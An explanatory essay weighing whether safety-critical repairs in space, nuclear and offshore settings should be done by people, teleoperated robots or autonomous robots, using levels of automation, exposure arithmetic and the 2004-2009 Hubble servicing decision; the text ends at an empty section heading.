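# Should safety-critical repairs be delegated to robots instead of people?

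## Repairs, degrees of robot autonomy and the human role

A repair is safety-critical if doing it badly, late or not at all could injure or kill people. Some of these repairs also endanger whoever carries them out, because the broken part is outside a space station, inside a nuclear plant, on the seabed or on a live power line. In such places, the operator (the company or agency that runs the equipment) can send a person, have a person control a robot from somewhere safer, or let a robot work unsupervised.

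The International Space Station cools its electronics by pumping liquid ammonia through external loops, which sometimes leak. In May 2013 NASA responded to a leak with a spacewalk, or extravehicular activity (EVA). The spacewalkers unbolted a pump and flow control unit from the station's truss and inspected the unit and its mounting, but found no sign of ammonia on either, according to *Successful EVA likely to have resolved ammonia leak* (2013). In a NASA test in late 2016, Dextre, the station's two-armed maintenance robot, carried a gas sensor along the outside of the station to record which gases are normally present there. Near the end of the test the sensor detected ammonia, and controllers on the ground moved it to within 12 inches of an isolation valve to pin down the source. The search needed no spacewalk, but it did not involve removing hardware, which the 2013 crew had done.

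The station is a crewed system, meaning that people live or work inside it and depend on its condition for their lives. Satellites, seabed installations and reactor vessels are remote systems, which people cannot reach quickly or safely. A botched repair on a crewed system threatens the people inside. On a remote system, it may not threaten anyone at first, but no one is there to correct it.

Every argument about who should do the work involves two quantities, exposure and mission risk. Exposure is the time a person spends in a hazard, or the dose that person receives there. Mission risk is the probability that a job fails to achieve its objectives, as distinct from the risk to the people doing it. A robot that jams halfway through adds to mission risk. It can also bring back exposure, because the operator may have to resort to fallback entry, which means sending a person into the hazard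 after a robot has failed to finish. How much this matters depends on how often robots fail. A repair can also fail by leaving a latent fault, a defect that nobody notices before the equipment returns to service.

### What "human in the loop" runs together

The phrase "human in the loop" mixes up where the person is, who decides each action, and who can stop the work. It therefore doesn't establish how much control the person has over the robot, though people often use it as if it did.

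Location is the easiest to separate from the rest. Soon after 1945, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms that let a worker handle radioactive material from outside a sealed "hot cell". The worker stood just beyond the wall and controlled every movement. According to the Canadian Space Agency, Dextre's controllers sit much further away, in Houston, Texas, or at the agency's headquarters in Longueuil, Quebec. The robot does most of its work while the station's crew sleeps. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who helped to found the study of remote manipulation, notes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that a person can also supervise a machine that is not remote. A technician standing next to a robot may leave all the movements to its software, while someone on another continent may control each joint by hand.

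The second question is who decides. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) define autonomous robotic systems as those whose controlling software is capable of making decisions without human intervention. Because this definition concerns capability, a robot that could choose its own next move still meets it when the operator requires a person to approve each one.

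Stopping a robot safely during a repair takes more than a stop button. In an experimental system at MIT in the late 1970s, a person could interrupt an automatic sequence by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick. The stick and the robot arm might then be in different positions, and the system had to deal with the mismatch before manual control could resume. The state of the repair also matters, because freezing the arm just after it has opened a coolant line leaves the line open. The right to stop a robot is useful only if the person has enough information to know when to use it, enough time to act, and a safe condition in which to stop the work.

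With these questions apart, the common terms become fairly exact:

- Human in the loop means that the machine cannot take a given step until a person commands or approves it.
- Human on the loop means that the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- Teleoperation means that a person directs the robot's movements from a distance.
- Supervised autonomy means that the robot plans and performs its own movements while a person approves steps, watches or stands ready to take over.
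- Unsupervised repair means that the machine starts, performs and closes the repair with no person approving or watching it at the time.

Teleoperation always puts a human in the loop. Supervised autonomy puts the human in the loop if the robot has to wait for approval, and on the loop otherwise. Somebody who only reads the robot's log the next morning is neither in the loop nor on it. Usage in the literature varies. Sheridan, for example, treats "telerobotics" as one form of teleoperation. In telerobotics, a person gives a robot goals, constraints and plans and gets back reports of progress and difficulties. It is clearer to call this supervised autonomy and to keep "teleoperation" for direct control of the robot's movements.

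### One leaking valve, seven steps

These terms apply to the individual steps of a repair. For example, an isolation valve in an ammonia cooling loop might start to leak. The search described below resembles what NASA did in 2016. The rest of the example is invented, and an operator could divide the work in many other ways.

1. Detect. The quantity of ammonia in the loop falls faster than it should, and monitoring software raises an alarm. The software does this alone, at any hour.
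2. Diagnose. The alarm shows that the loop is leaking but not where. Controllers teleoperate a robot arm that carries a gas sensor along the pipework until the readings point to the valve.
3. Isolate from energy. Somebody or something has to shut off the flow on both sides of the valve, release the trapped pressure and cut the power to anything that could move or heat up. Shutting the loop also takes cooling away from working equipment, so the software proposes the sequence and waits for a person to approve it. The human is in the loop.
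4. Gain access. The robot removes covers and insulation by following a plan of its own, while a controller watches the video with a hand near the stop button. The human is on the loop.
5. Fix. The old valve has seized, which no plan foresaw, and a controller takes over the arm to work it loose and fit the replacement. This is teleoperation again. In another version of the story, it is a spacewalk.
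6. Test. Software refills the loop in stages and compares the pressure with the expected curve. The robot passes the gas sensor over the joint a second time, a use that the Canadian Space Agency foresaw for the station's leak locator.
7. Return to service. A person reviews the test results and puts the loop back to work. A latent fault, by definition, gets past this point.

This repair can't usefully be classed as autonomous or not, because the robot did some steps alone, some under observation and some under almost complete human control. The steps also depend on one another. A wrong diagnosis makes a flawless fix useless, and an incomplete isolation can injure whoever comes to do the repair, even if the machine that carried out the isolation met its own criteria for success.

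Industry has automated the steps of repair unevenly. *Maintenance automation* (Friedrich, Gulde and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field in a manuscript dated 2022, described fault diagnosis and condition monitoring as well-established, while people still carried out most corrections. Robots did maintenance mainly in places that people could not enter, and most of that work was inspection. Where robots did perform service tasks, engineers had programmed both the task and the arm's path by hand. The system that Friedrich and colleagues built uses design drawings and camera data to work out how to take an assembly apart, then does so and puts parts back together. They state that it covers disassembly and assembly but not repair tasks, so it automates gaining access and the more predictable part of fixing. The survey is several years old, so it is a more reliable guide to where automation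 began than to where it stands now.

### Levels and functions

Engineers have long wanted a scale for all this. The best known comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It has ten levels, which later authors usually give in roughly this form:

| Level | The computer's part | The person's part |
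|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Takes every decision and action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among those |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepts it or does something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts after a fixed delay | Can veto during the delay |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
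| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own rules call for it | May never hear of it |
| 10 | Selects and carries out everything, ignoring the person | Has no part |

The lowest levels of the scale have changed a little over time. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), at the lowest levels of the 1978 original, a human does everything until the computer takes over to execute the decision. That makes sense for an undersea arm, where a machine always has to make the final movement.

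For a single step of the valve job, such as closing the valve upstream of the leak, levels 1 to 5 keep a human in the loop. Level 6 comes closest to a human on the loop, but the person can veto the step only before it starts, and the scale has no separate level for someone who can stop a movement already under way. From level 7 upward, nobody approves the step, and the levels differ only in what people hear about it later.

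The larger problem is that the scale has a single axis, so every gain in automation counts as a loss of human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman calls the scale "mind-limiting" and makes the same criticism of the six levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers adopted for self-driving cars. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim for a lot of both. A robot would score high on both if it tightened each bolt by itself, within force limits that a person had set and could change, and had a display of the readings and a working stop. This seems right about a whole machine, but for any single action, such as opening the line, the robot still either waits for a person or does not.

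*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) had already made the scale more flexible by dividing a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation. These are acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In the isolation step, sensors read the pressures (acquiring), software works out which valves would cut off the leak (analyzing), a person picks the sequence (deciding), and motors turn the valves (acting). Automation is high in every function except deciding, which is where most people would want the human to be. But that person relies on what the sensors and software report, so if the software has picked out the wrong valve, the person ends up approving that valve.

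Each of the seven steps involves all four functions: some sensing, some analysis, a decision and an action. Describing how autonomous a repair is therefore takes closer to twenty-eight answers than one. No operator would fill in such a grid for every leaking valve, and the boundaries are not always clear, since a technician who lifts off a cover often learns something that changes the diagnosis. Still, the grid helps identify which steps and functions a vague claim of autonomy actually covers.

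Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. When a robot takes over a repair, the person's job becomes watching the robot. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described such jobs as combining "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Experiments can test whether people in these jobs catch mistakes.

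### Three kinds of control software

The level of autonomy describes who approves a robot's actions but not how its software selects them, which can differ considerably between robots that look alike from the outside.

A fixed program carries out steps that engineers wrote in advance, including the tests that determine which branch to follow. The MIT system of the 1970s could take a nut off a bolt by gripping it, turning it half a circle and pulling. If the pull met more than a set force, the system treated the nut as still on, let go and turned it again. Newer fixed programs can be more flexible. In the design that Luckcuck and colleagues propose for nuclear sites, the software chooses among plans that people wrote beforehand. A rover that meets an obstacle on the way to one inspection point, for example, switches to the plan for another.

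A learned policy is control software that engineers train on examples or by trial and error instead of programming step by step. It might turn camera images directly into gripper movements, in which case engineers couldn't find out why the gripper moved left by reading the code.

A language-model planner uses a model trained on large amounts of text to turn a plain instruction, such as "replace the leaking valve", into a list of steps for other software to execute. It can plan a job that nobody scripted, but a wrong plan may read as smoothly as a correct one.

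The choice of AI technique affects how much of a robot's behaviour people can check beforehand. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) write in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that systems that reason with explicit rules and symbols are often more transparent and easier to verify, while machine-learning systems usually scale better to large and varied problems. Many designs combine the two. For example, a robot could get its plan from a language model, grip a valve with a learned policy and use a fixed program to limit the force of the wrench. Any of these systems can run under close supervision or none, so knowing that a robot uses AI reveals little about whether a person is overseeing it.

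### Four answers

Operators, engineers and regulators have given four broad answers to the question of who or what should repair a failed part. The first is to keep people out of the hazard wherever a machine can do the job. The second is to send people, and accept their exposure because of what a person on the spot can do. The third is to have a person control the machine from a distance. The fourth is to let robots work unsupervised on tasks where they have proved reliable. These answers overlap, since keeping people out of the hazard does not determine how closely anyone should direct the machine.

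## The case for keeping people away from danger

The argument for keeping people away from hazards starts with a ranking that safety specialists apply to all kinds of workplace dangers. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), lists five kinds of protection in order of preference. Elimination, which removes the hazard at its source, comes first. Next come substitution (using a safer material or process), engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation, and administrative controls such as training and limits on access. Personal protective equipment comes last, partly because it works only when people use it correctly and consistently.

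A spacewalk to replace a leaking ammonia valve depends heavily on the two lowest levels of NIOSH's hierarchy of controls, because the spacesuit is protective equipment and the crew's training is an administrative control. A robot would let the operator move up the hierarchy, but how far is debatable because NIOSH does not give robots a place in it. The robot seems closest to an engineering control, which keeps an existing hazard from reaching people. Supporters might call it elimination, which NIOSH prefers "because no exposure can occur", since nobody is outside. But the ammonia is still there, and it could hurt anyone who went out to free a jammed robot. To eliminate the hazard, the operator would need a cooling system without ammonia.

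Many hazardous industries also work under a duty to keep risk, or radiation dose, as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This is more demanding than a fixed limit. An operator whose workers receive half the permitted dose must still add a cheap shield if it would halve the dose again. Once a robot can do a job well, the operator has to justify sending a person, even if people have done the job for decades.

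The word "reasonably" also lets the operator weigh cost, delay and the chance that the robot will fail. Mitchell, Baniqued and colleagues (2023) observe in *Lessons learned*, a study of robot teams for nuclear sites, that in most examples so far, robots have increased safety but reduced efficiency. For a routine inspection, that may only cost money. But a slow safety-critical repair can injure the people waiting for it, so using a robot to spare a worker an hour of exposure outside may harm the people inside.

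### Who makes the argument

Nuclear clean-up bodies have made this argument policy. In January 2020 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), which is responsible for dismantling the UK's oldest nuclear sites, announced its "Grand Challenges". Under one of these, "moving humans away from harm", it wanted people to carry out 50% fewer decommissioning activities in hazardous environments by 2030. In *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?*, Sellafield Ltd, part of the NDA group, says it plans to use more four-legged robots "in areas where we don't want humans to be".

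The NDA's aim counts activities, not hours or doses. An operator could meet it by giving robots many quick inspections while people kept the few jobs that cause most of the exposure. In its interim update for 2025/26, the NDA graded its progress on a scale from "threshold" (a small amount of progress) to "stretch" (challenge completed). It placed the remote decommissioning of gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets where workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves, near "stretch". That grade was based mainly on a remotely controlled arm that had cleaned two gloveboxes, so it reflects whether the technology works more than how many people it has kept out of danger.

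The update is more informative about building surveys. The NDA had wanted to do all external monitoring of buildings remotely by 2025, but people it consulted called this unrealistic. Its sites now survey buildings remotely by default and send a person only when there is a clear reason to. The ALARP duty implies roughly the same approach to repairs, in which the operator may still send a person but has to explain why.

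Offshore oil and gas companies make a similar case and also count the journey to the site among the dangers. Anders Røyrøy, a robotics researcher at the Norwegian company Equinor, describes suitable jobs as "dangerous, dirty, distant, or dull" in JPT's *AI Meets HMI*, a trade-press survey from around 2020. One of his projects is a robot that cleans heat exchanger tubes with high-pressure water, a job that can expose workers to dangerous chemicals. The heat exchanger keeps running while the robot works, so this safer method also avoids downtime.

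The French company Total went further and considered platforms with no permanent staff. Crews generally visit such installations every two or three months. If one visit a year is enough, the operator can leave out the living quarters, catering and evacuation boats, and it needs fewer helicopter and boat trips, which are also risky. Total's project manager, Jean-Michel Munoz, cautioned that the benefits would come only once the company had mastered running a fleet of robots on a remote installation.

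This is also the kind of automation the public finds easiest to accept. In a survey reported by JPT, 85% of US adults said they would support restricting workforce automation to dangerous or unhealthy jobs.

In *The End of Astronauts*, the astronomers Goldsmith and Rees make the broadest claim for robots, arguing that space exploration beyond low Earth orbit should proceed without people. Physics World quotes their opening statement that machines can perform in space "more efficiently, less expensively and more safely than humans can". Their essay *The end of astronauts* makes the same case but acknowledges that the first geologist on the Moon noticed strange orange soil, and that nobody at the time claimed an automated explorer could have done so. They answer that robots will keep getting better, "while human bodies will not".

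The book is about exploration, but an extract in WIRED also covers the best-known repairs in orbit. Astronauts visited the Hubble Space Telescope five times, first to make it usable and then to extend its life by decades. Goldsmith and Rees call this by far astronauts' greatest achievement in low Earth orbit, but note that each mission cost about a billion dollars in today's money, roughly the price of a replacement telescope. The operator of a remote system may therefore be able to let it fail and launch another instead of sending a person or a robot to repair it. That does not help on a crewed system, where the people inside need the cooling to work now.

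### How dangerous spacewalks are

All these arguments assume that the work is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding. NASA's *Significant Incidents and Close Calls in Human Spaceflight* (2018) counted 409 spacewalks by 15 June 2018, of which 80, or 20%, had a significant incident or close call. The 2024 version raised the totals to 97 out of 481 by 30 August 2024, again 20%. No spacewalker died in either period. The counts cover American, Russian and Chinese spacewalks since 1965, including walks on the Moon, so many were not repairs.

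Trouble has become less common on recent spacewalks, although the overall share stayed at 20%. The total of troubled spacewalks rose by 17 between the two editions, but only seven of those listed took place after June 2018, about 10% of the 72 new spacewalks. The rest of the rise must come from older spacewalks that NASA added later. The 2024 list includes 8 of the 18 spacewalks of the 1960s, when several astronauts worked too hard for their suits to keep them cool, and 6 of the 60 from 2020 onwards. NASA may still add to the recent figure in hindsight, as it has done with earlier ones.

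Many of these incidents were minor. Nine of the 15 spacewalks with crew injuries involved irritated eyes, in many cases probably from the anti-fog agent in the helmet. In the worst incident, on 16 July 2013, so much water collected in an astronaut's helmet that NASA describes the event as a near-drowning. A crew member had noticed water in a helmet on the previous American spacewalk, a week earlier.

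In February 2001, a spacewalker was sprayed with ammonia, the hazard in the leaking-valve example, and had to go through decontamination. In 2010, ammonia leaked from pipe connectors and reached spacewalkers three more times.

Spacewalkers can also damage the spacecraft. In 1991 a spacewalker from the Russian station Mir accidentally kicked off an antenna, and nobody noticed until a later spacewalk. NASA lists 53 spacewalks on which something drifted away by accident. Robots can bump into equipment and drop tools too, so these accidents support the case for robots only if robots have them less often.

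The absence of deaths in 481 spacewalks is compatible with a very small risk, but also with one that most employers would find intolerable. If every spacewalk had a 1 in 160 chance of killing someone, there would still be about a 5% chance of completing 481 without a death. The total time spent on spacewalks, about 2,700 hours, does not show which is true either. NASA counts an hour once however many people are outside.

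Engineers have to estimate rarer dangers. Paté-Cornell and Sachon (2001), in *Risks of particle hits during space walks in low Earth orbit*, combined data on the flow of tiny meteoroids and orbital debris with laboratory tests of the American spacesuit's resistance to impacts. For a peak year of station construction, in which NASA expected 624 hours of spacewalks, they calculated the chance of a death from a particle strike to be about 1.4 in 1,000, or 1.1 in 1,000 with extra shielding. Dividing by 624 gives about 2.2 in a million per hour, or 1.8 with the shielding. The average spacewalk in NASA's count lasted about 5.6 hours, so the risk without extra shielding is about 1 in 80,000 per spacewalk. If the 624 hours are hours with two people outside, each person's risk is about half that.

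This is closer to a lower bound than to the full risk of a spacewalk. It leaves out water in the helmet, cooling or oxygen supply failures, carbon dioxide build-up, ammonia, electric shock, and drifting away from the station. It is also 25 years old. Lear, Hoffman and Hyde explain in *A Historical Overview of International Space Station Extravehicular Activity* that NASA now calculates the particle risk of each station spacewalk separately. The calculation uses the spacewalkers' route, work sites, time outside and the direction their suits face, and debris models that allow for recent satellite break-ups. It distinguishes a leak of any size from a hole in the suit's inner layer of 4 millimetres or more, which is too large for the suit to compensate for. NASA considers the results when scheduling spacewalks, which is an administrative control in NIOSH's terms.

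The journey to the work site may be far more dangerous than the work. The space shuttle crashed twice in 135 launches, or about 1.5% of the time (WIRED's extract rounds these figures). That is more than a thousand times the estimated risk of a particle strike during a single spacewalk. If a crew flies up only to make a repair, the repair's risk includes the flight, and NASA cited crew safety when it cancelled a Hubble mission in 2004. Astronauts who live on the space station have already taken that risk, so a robot spares them only the risk of the spacewalk, unless robots become good enough for the station to need a smaller crew.

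### Measuring danger on Earth

The choice of denominator matters just as much for power lines, confined spaces and diving. A robot replaces a person for particular hours of work, so the useful figure is the risk in those hours, and a rate per worker per year can be badly misleading. Suppose a technician works 2,000 hours a year and spends 100 of them next to live wires. If nearly all the fatal accidents happen in those 100 hours, the risk per hour there is about 20 times the yearly average. A trade with a fairly low annual death rate may therefore include a few tasks that nobody should do by hand.

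An operator has to track both the radiation dose to each worker and the total for all workers. Job rotation, one of NIOSH's administrative controls, lowers only the individual dose. If ten workers each spend six minutes at a reactor valve, each receives a tenth of the dose that one worker would get in an hour there. The total is the same, or higher if each worker needs an extra minute to find the valve and get out. A robot can reduce both the individual and total doses, which limits on each worker's time can't do.

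Counting all the exposure can also change which jobs look most urgent. According to Mitchell and colleagues, UK nuclear operators must measure radiation levels at least once a year in facilities they are cleaning out. Each survey may be short, but workers are exposed again each time for as long as the clean-up lasts. These routine surveys may add more to the total than a rare and frightening repair.

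### The people who install and rescue the robot

Critics can reply that people still have to install robots in hazardous places, service them and retrieve them when they break down. Sellafield Ltd's *RrOBO world first demonstrates the future of nuclear clean-up* describes the arm that the NDA counted among its successes. Engineers spent months designing it and testing it off-site before they fitted it to two existing gloveboxes. At Fukushima, workers received radiation doses during robot work.

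This is a matter of arithmetic, and the answer depends on the job. Let H be the exposure if people do the repair by hand. With a robot, people spend I on installing it, spread over n repairs, and S on supporting it each time. The robot fails to finish with probability p, and then people face an exposure F in a fallback entry. The robot reduces total exposure if

I/n + S + pF < H

Suppose a manual repair takes 10 person-hours in the hazard, while installing a robot takes 12 and supporting it takes 1 per repair. If the robot fails, a crew needs 15 person-hours to remove it and do the repair by hand. With a failure rate of one in ten, using the robot reduces total time in the hazard from the second repair onwards. With a failure rate of one in two, it only breaks even at the eighth. This invented example shows why the objection is serious for a one-off job with an unproven robot and much weaker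 for a permanently installed robot with regular work.

Operators can also reduce the risk to people from installing and recovering robots. A robot that walks in avoids most of the installation work. At NDA sites, the four-legged robot Spot has operated an electrical isolation switch, a task that would otherwise have taken people into a high-risk area. The risk from recovery is harder to reduce, and Mitchell and colleagues propose that robots should help one another when one of them fails. They tested a mixed team of robots at a site in Cumbria that imitates a nuclear facility but contains no radiation hazard. They also warn that a robot fleet must not become an operational hazard, presumably by breaking down in a doorway that people need, for example. NIOSH advises comparing the new risks of a substitution with the original ones, and this advice applies equally to robots.

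### Whether safer repairs lead to more dangerous plant

The other objection is that operators may respond to the added safety by accepting more danger elsewhere, which is called risk compensation. An operator that has to send people to fix leaking valves has a strong reason to buy valves that rarely leak. If a robot does the repairs, that reason weakens, and the operator may put off replacing old equipment or accept higher radiation levels in rooms that people no longer enter.

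On a crewed system, the residents would live with more frequent leaks and depend more often on the robot getting the repair right. Keeping the repair crew away from danger could therefore increase the danger to the residents. The leaks would matter little if only the repair crew were at risk, because the crew is now somewhere else.

Industrial sites can be designed differently once robots maintain them. Total's plans for unstaffed platforms, for example, leave out the living quarters and evacuation boats. This makes sense if nobody is there, and does not in itself mean accepting more danger. But it increases the risk to people sent to deal with a failed robot, because they have to bring their own shelter and means of escape.

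Supporters of robots can fairly reply that the same principles that favour the robot also forbid the neglect. The hierarchy of controls still ranks removing a hazard above finding a safer way to live with it. NIOSH adds that elimination and substitution are easiest while equipment is being designed, before anyone needs to decide who will repair it. The ALARP duty covers the risk from the plant as well as the risk to the repair crew. The weakness of this reply is that operators may not do what these principles require, as the objection predicts.

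Tracking leaks per year and total exposure would help a plant's operator see whether its standards are slipping. If the operator tracks only the exposure per repair, a robot will look like a success even if the number of leaks doubles.

Relaxing a precaution can be justified, however. Electric charge that builds up on the space station could send a current through a spacewalker's body, and NASA used to require that every spacewalk have shock protection that would still work after two failures. *International Space Station Spacecraft Charging Hazards*, by Koontz, Castillo and colleagues, reports about 69 million seconds of data collected from 2006 to 2018 with the station's charge-control devices off. The voltage at the ends of the station's truss passed the safety threshold for 2,383 of those seconds, or about one in 29,000. Because of these measurements, and because some of the old precautions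 were themselves "somewhat risky", NASA replaced the blanket requirement with a system that detects dangerous conditions in advance and warns the station's managers.

Koontz and colleagues say this would probably not be acceptable if the Sun were as active as it typically was in the twentieth century. NASA reviews the measurements every year. An operator that wants to relax its maintenance standards because a robot now does the repairs could reasonably have to meet the same conditions, by providing data showing the risk is low and committing to restore the old standard if the data change.

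## The case for sending people

People who would still send a technician or an astronaut usually point to faults that nobody planned for. A person on site can notice a bent bracket, feel a thread strip, borrow a part from elsewhere and try again. A robot that can do only what its designers foresaw may leave the equipment broken. The dispute over the Hubble Space Telescope between 2004 and 2009 is a good test of this claim, because experts compared a crew and a robot for much the same repairs, and a crew then carried them out.

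### The decision about Hubble

NASA designed Hubble for astronauts to service, and shuttle crews serviced it four times between 1993 and 2002. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing its crew. In January 2004 NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, cancelled the next visit to Hubble because of the risk to the astronauts. In March he told engineers to study a robotic mission instead.

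Astronomers and members of Congress objected. According to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *NRC Panel Endorses Shuttle Servicing Mission to Hubble* (2004), O'Keefe then asked the National Research Council to analyze the options. Its committee of 21 included roboticists as well as former astronauts, NASA officials and astronomers. In its report, *Assessment of Options for Extending the Life of the Hubble Space Telescope* (2005), the committee firmly favored sending astronauts.

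NASA planned for an uncrewed spacecraft to catch Hubble with a long arm and dock with it. A two-armed robot based on Dextre, which had not yet flown, would then change the parts. Signals would take up to two seconds to make the round trip, so controllers could not safely steer the arm by hand during the capture. For the repairs, they could use supervised autonomy, in which the robot makes short scripted moves and a person checks each result before allowing the next. The National Research Council committee thought this feasible in principle but "very tedious", and noted that nobody had tested it systematically on a job lasting weeks or months.

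Hubble's design made the robot's work harder. Like earlier crews, astronauts could swap three boxes to replace the six gyroscopes that help point the telescope. The robot would have had to install new gyroscopes on a new camera and run a cable around the outside of the telescope to a test port on its computer. Some instruments had as little as half a centimetre of clearance, and Hubble lacked the visual markers that help a robot line itself up.

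The schedule was another problem. NASA allowed 39 months to develop the robotic mission, and the committee called the likelihood of success in that time "remote". An independent study by the Aerospace Corporation found 65 months more likely. The robot would then be ready in about February 2010, but failing gyroscopes would probably stop Hubble's scientific work in mid to late 2007, leaving a gap of about 29 months. A shuttle could reach Hubble as early as July 2006, avoiding the gap. The committee estimated the probability of not getting three years of science after the repair at about 30% for the astronauts and 80% for the robot.

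### Where the 80% comes from

The National Research Council committee took both figures from a model of random failures in Hubble's electronics, not from a comparison of human and robotic skill. All the electronics worked in October 2004, and under the model they had a 50% chance of supporting science for another four and a half years. Astronauts could fix whatever had failed by the time they arrived, so the committee counted the risk of failure from their visit. Three years later, it would be 31%. The robot could fit new batteries and gyroscopes, but the committee thought it unlikely to be able to repair unforeseen failures in the electronics, so it counted the robot's risk from 2004. That risk would already be 59% when the robot arrived and would reach 82% three years later.

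The robot's later arrival explains more of the difference in risk than its limited abilities do. If the robot had reached Hubble in July 2006, the earliest date for the shuttle, its three years would have ended in mid-2009. Interpolating between the committee's figures gives a failure risk of about 52% by then. Of the 51 percentage points between the astronauts and the robot, about 21 come from failures that only the astronauts could fix, and about 30 come from the robot's later arrival. Even a perfectly dexterous robot would have had a mission risk of 82% if it had arrived in 2010 and made only the planned repairs.

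Neither figure includes the chance that the repair itself would go wrong. The Aerospace Corporation put the robotic mission's probability of failure at about 50%, citing its unproven technology. The astronauts' figure also leaves out the chance that no shuttle would be available, which the committee estimated at 10% to 20%. Including that raises their mission risk from 31% to between 38% and 45%. The committee cautioned that the model depends on many assumptions and is most useful for comparing options. The model's ranking seems sound for Hubble in 2005, but the 30% and 80% are not general failure rates for people and robots.

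### The risk to the crew

O'Keefe gave the National Research Council committee three reasons for the cancellation. A Hubble flight would be more dangerous than a flight to the space station, it would take extra time and money to prepare, and NASA needed the discipline to implement its new safety requirements in full. The committee focused on how much more dangerous a Hubble flight would be. NASA was planning another 25 to 30 shuttle flights to finish the station, and the committee treated the risk of those flights as already accepted, without judging whether it was justified.

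Missions to the station and to Hubble differed mainly in what would happen if the shuttle was damaged during launch. A stranded crew could shelter at the station for 30 to 90 days. At Hubble, the crew could last 17 to 30 days by shutting down most of the shuttle's systems, so a rescue shuttle would have to be waiting on a second launch pad. Moving the crew to the rescue shuttle would take three spacewalks. But the station was not perfectly safe either, because its life support had no backup with ten people aboard.

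The committee also noted that launch and landing carried the vast majority of the risk and were about equally dangerous for both destinations. NASA was redesigning the shuttle's fuel tank to stop dangerous debris from striking the heat shield, which would make a rescue less likely to be needed. The committee concluded that the difference in risk between the two flights was very small. Because a repair was likely to succeed and Hubble was so valuable to science, it judged the mission "worth the risk".

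By one estimate, the Hubble flight would add about a percent to the total risk of losing astronauts. The shuttle's full record gives a similar figure. At a loss rate of about 1.5% per flight, 25 to 30 flights carry roughly a one in three chance of at least one disaster, and another flight adds about one percentage point. But the seven people on board face the full 1.5% risk, regardless of how many other flights NASA makes.

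The committee's argument is therefore strong as a point about consistency, because an agency prepared to fly 25 more crews to the station could hardly call one flight to Hubble intolerable. But someone who thought the station flights were too dangerous could use the same comparison to argue for cancelling both. The reasoning also sets no limit on the number of flights, since each further one would add only about a percent.

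In October 2006 O'Keefe's successor, Michael Griffin, reinstated the mission. NASA kept a second shuttle and crew ready for a rescue. *Extravehicular Activity Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview for Thermal Protection System Repair* (Bigler, Canga and Duncan, 2010) describes how NASA also compared the risks of rescuing the crew with those of a spacewalk to repair the heat shield. The crew might therefore have had to make a second safety-critical repair, on their own spacecraft, to get home.

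### What happened in 2009

The shuttle Atlantis took off for Hubble on 11 May 2009, nearly three years after the earliest date the committee had considered. That was only nine months before the date it thought most likely for the robot, so the astronauts had lost most of their head start. The telescope had also held up better than the committee feared. NASA's *10 Years Ago, Hubble’s Final Servicing Mission Made It Better Than Ever* (2019) mentions one interruption of about a month to its science.

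An unforeseen fault caused part of the delay. Shortly before a launch planned for October 2008, the unit that controls Hubble's instruments and formats their data began to malfunction. Building a new one would have taken years, so engineers spent about six months assembling a replacement from stored parts and a simulator on the ground, and the astronauts installed it. The committee had predicted that a robotic mission could cope with such a fault only if the fault was unusually simple and came early in the mission's development. The episode supports the committee's decision to restart the clock only for the astronauts, although most of the improvising took place on the ground.

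On the first spacewalk, a bolt holding the old camera stuck, but the astronauts freed it. On the fourth, Michael Massimino and Michael Good had to replace the power supply of a spectrograph, an instrument that splits light into its wavelengths. The spectrograph's designers had not meant anyone to replace that part, and it sat behind a panel held on by 111 screws. A handrail blocked the panel. Massimino removed three of the handrail's screws, but his power tool stripped the fourth.

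He tried one bit after another without success, and the repair stopped for about four hours. Engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center then worked out that he could tear the handrail off, though a sharp edge could puncture his suit and loose pieces could float away. He braced himself and pulled until it broke free. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No spacewalk in the park* (2009), the spacewalk lasted eight hours and two minutes, and problems with a tool also delayed the work. Physics Today's *Astronauts fix Hubble by hitting it* (2009) reports that the crew ran out of time to install a protective blanket that day.

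Supporters of sending people can fairly claim this as a success, although the astronaut had stripped the screw himself and people on Earth found the solution. He contributed by judging how hard to pull and by pulling safely in a cramped space that the robot's designers would have had to prepare for. A strong enough robot with good force sensing might have torn off the handrail under the same engineers' direction, but in 2005 nobody had shown that a robot could do this in space.

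Surprises were common on earlier visits to Hubble as well. The National Research Council committee listed nine documented problems on the 18 spacewalks of the first four missions: six in 1993, two in 1997, one in 1999 and none in 2002. The decline suggests that practice helped. Some problems were minor, such as a lost radio link, where another crew member could relay messages. Others could have led to the loss of an instrument or worse. In 1993 a set of doors that must close for the telescope to work would not line up, and the crew pulled them into place with a device meant for securing cargo. In 1997 an astronaut noticed a bent pin in an electrical connector and fetched a spare cable. A robot would have needed a spare cable on board and a camera good enough to show the bent pin.

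The crews completed every planned task on those four missions. The committee also looked at five earlier flights on which astronauts had to improvise while retrieving or repairing satellites. On one in 1984, an astronaut tried to steady a tumbling satellite by hand and made the tumbling worse, but the crew eventually caught it with the shuttle's robotic arm. On another in 1985, the crew made a tool to flip a satellite's switch, but the satellite still did not start, and a later crew had to repair it. The committee counted eight of the nine flights as complete successes. That record is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the committee chose some of the flights because the crews had improvised.

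### Repairs that the crew depends on

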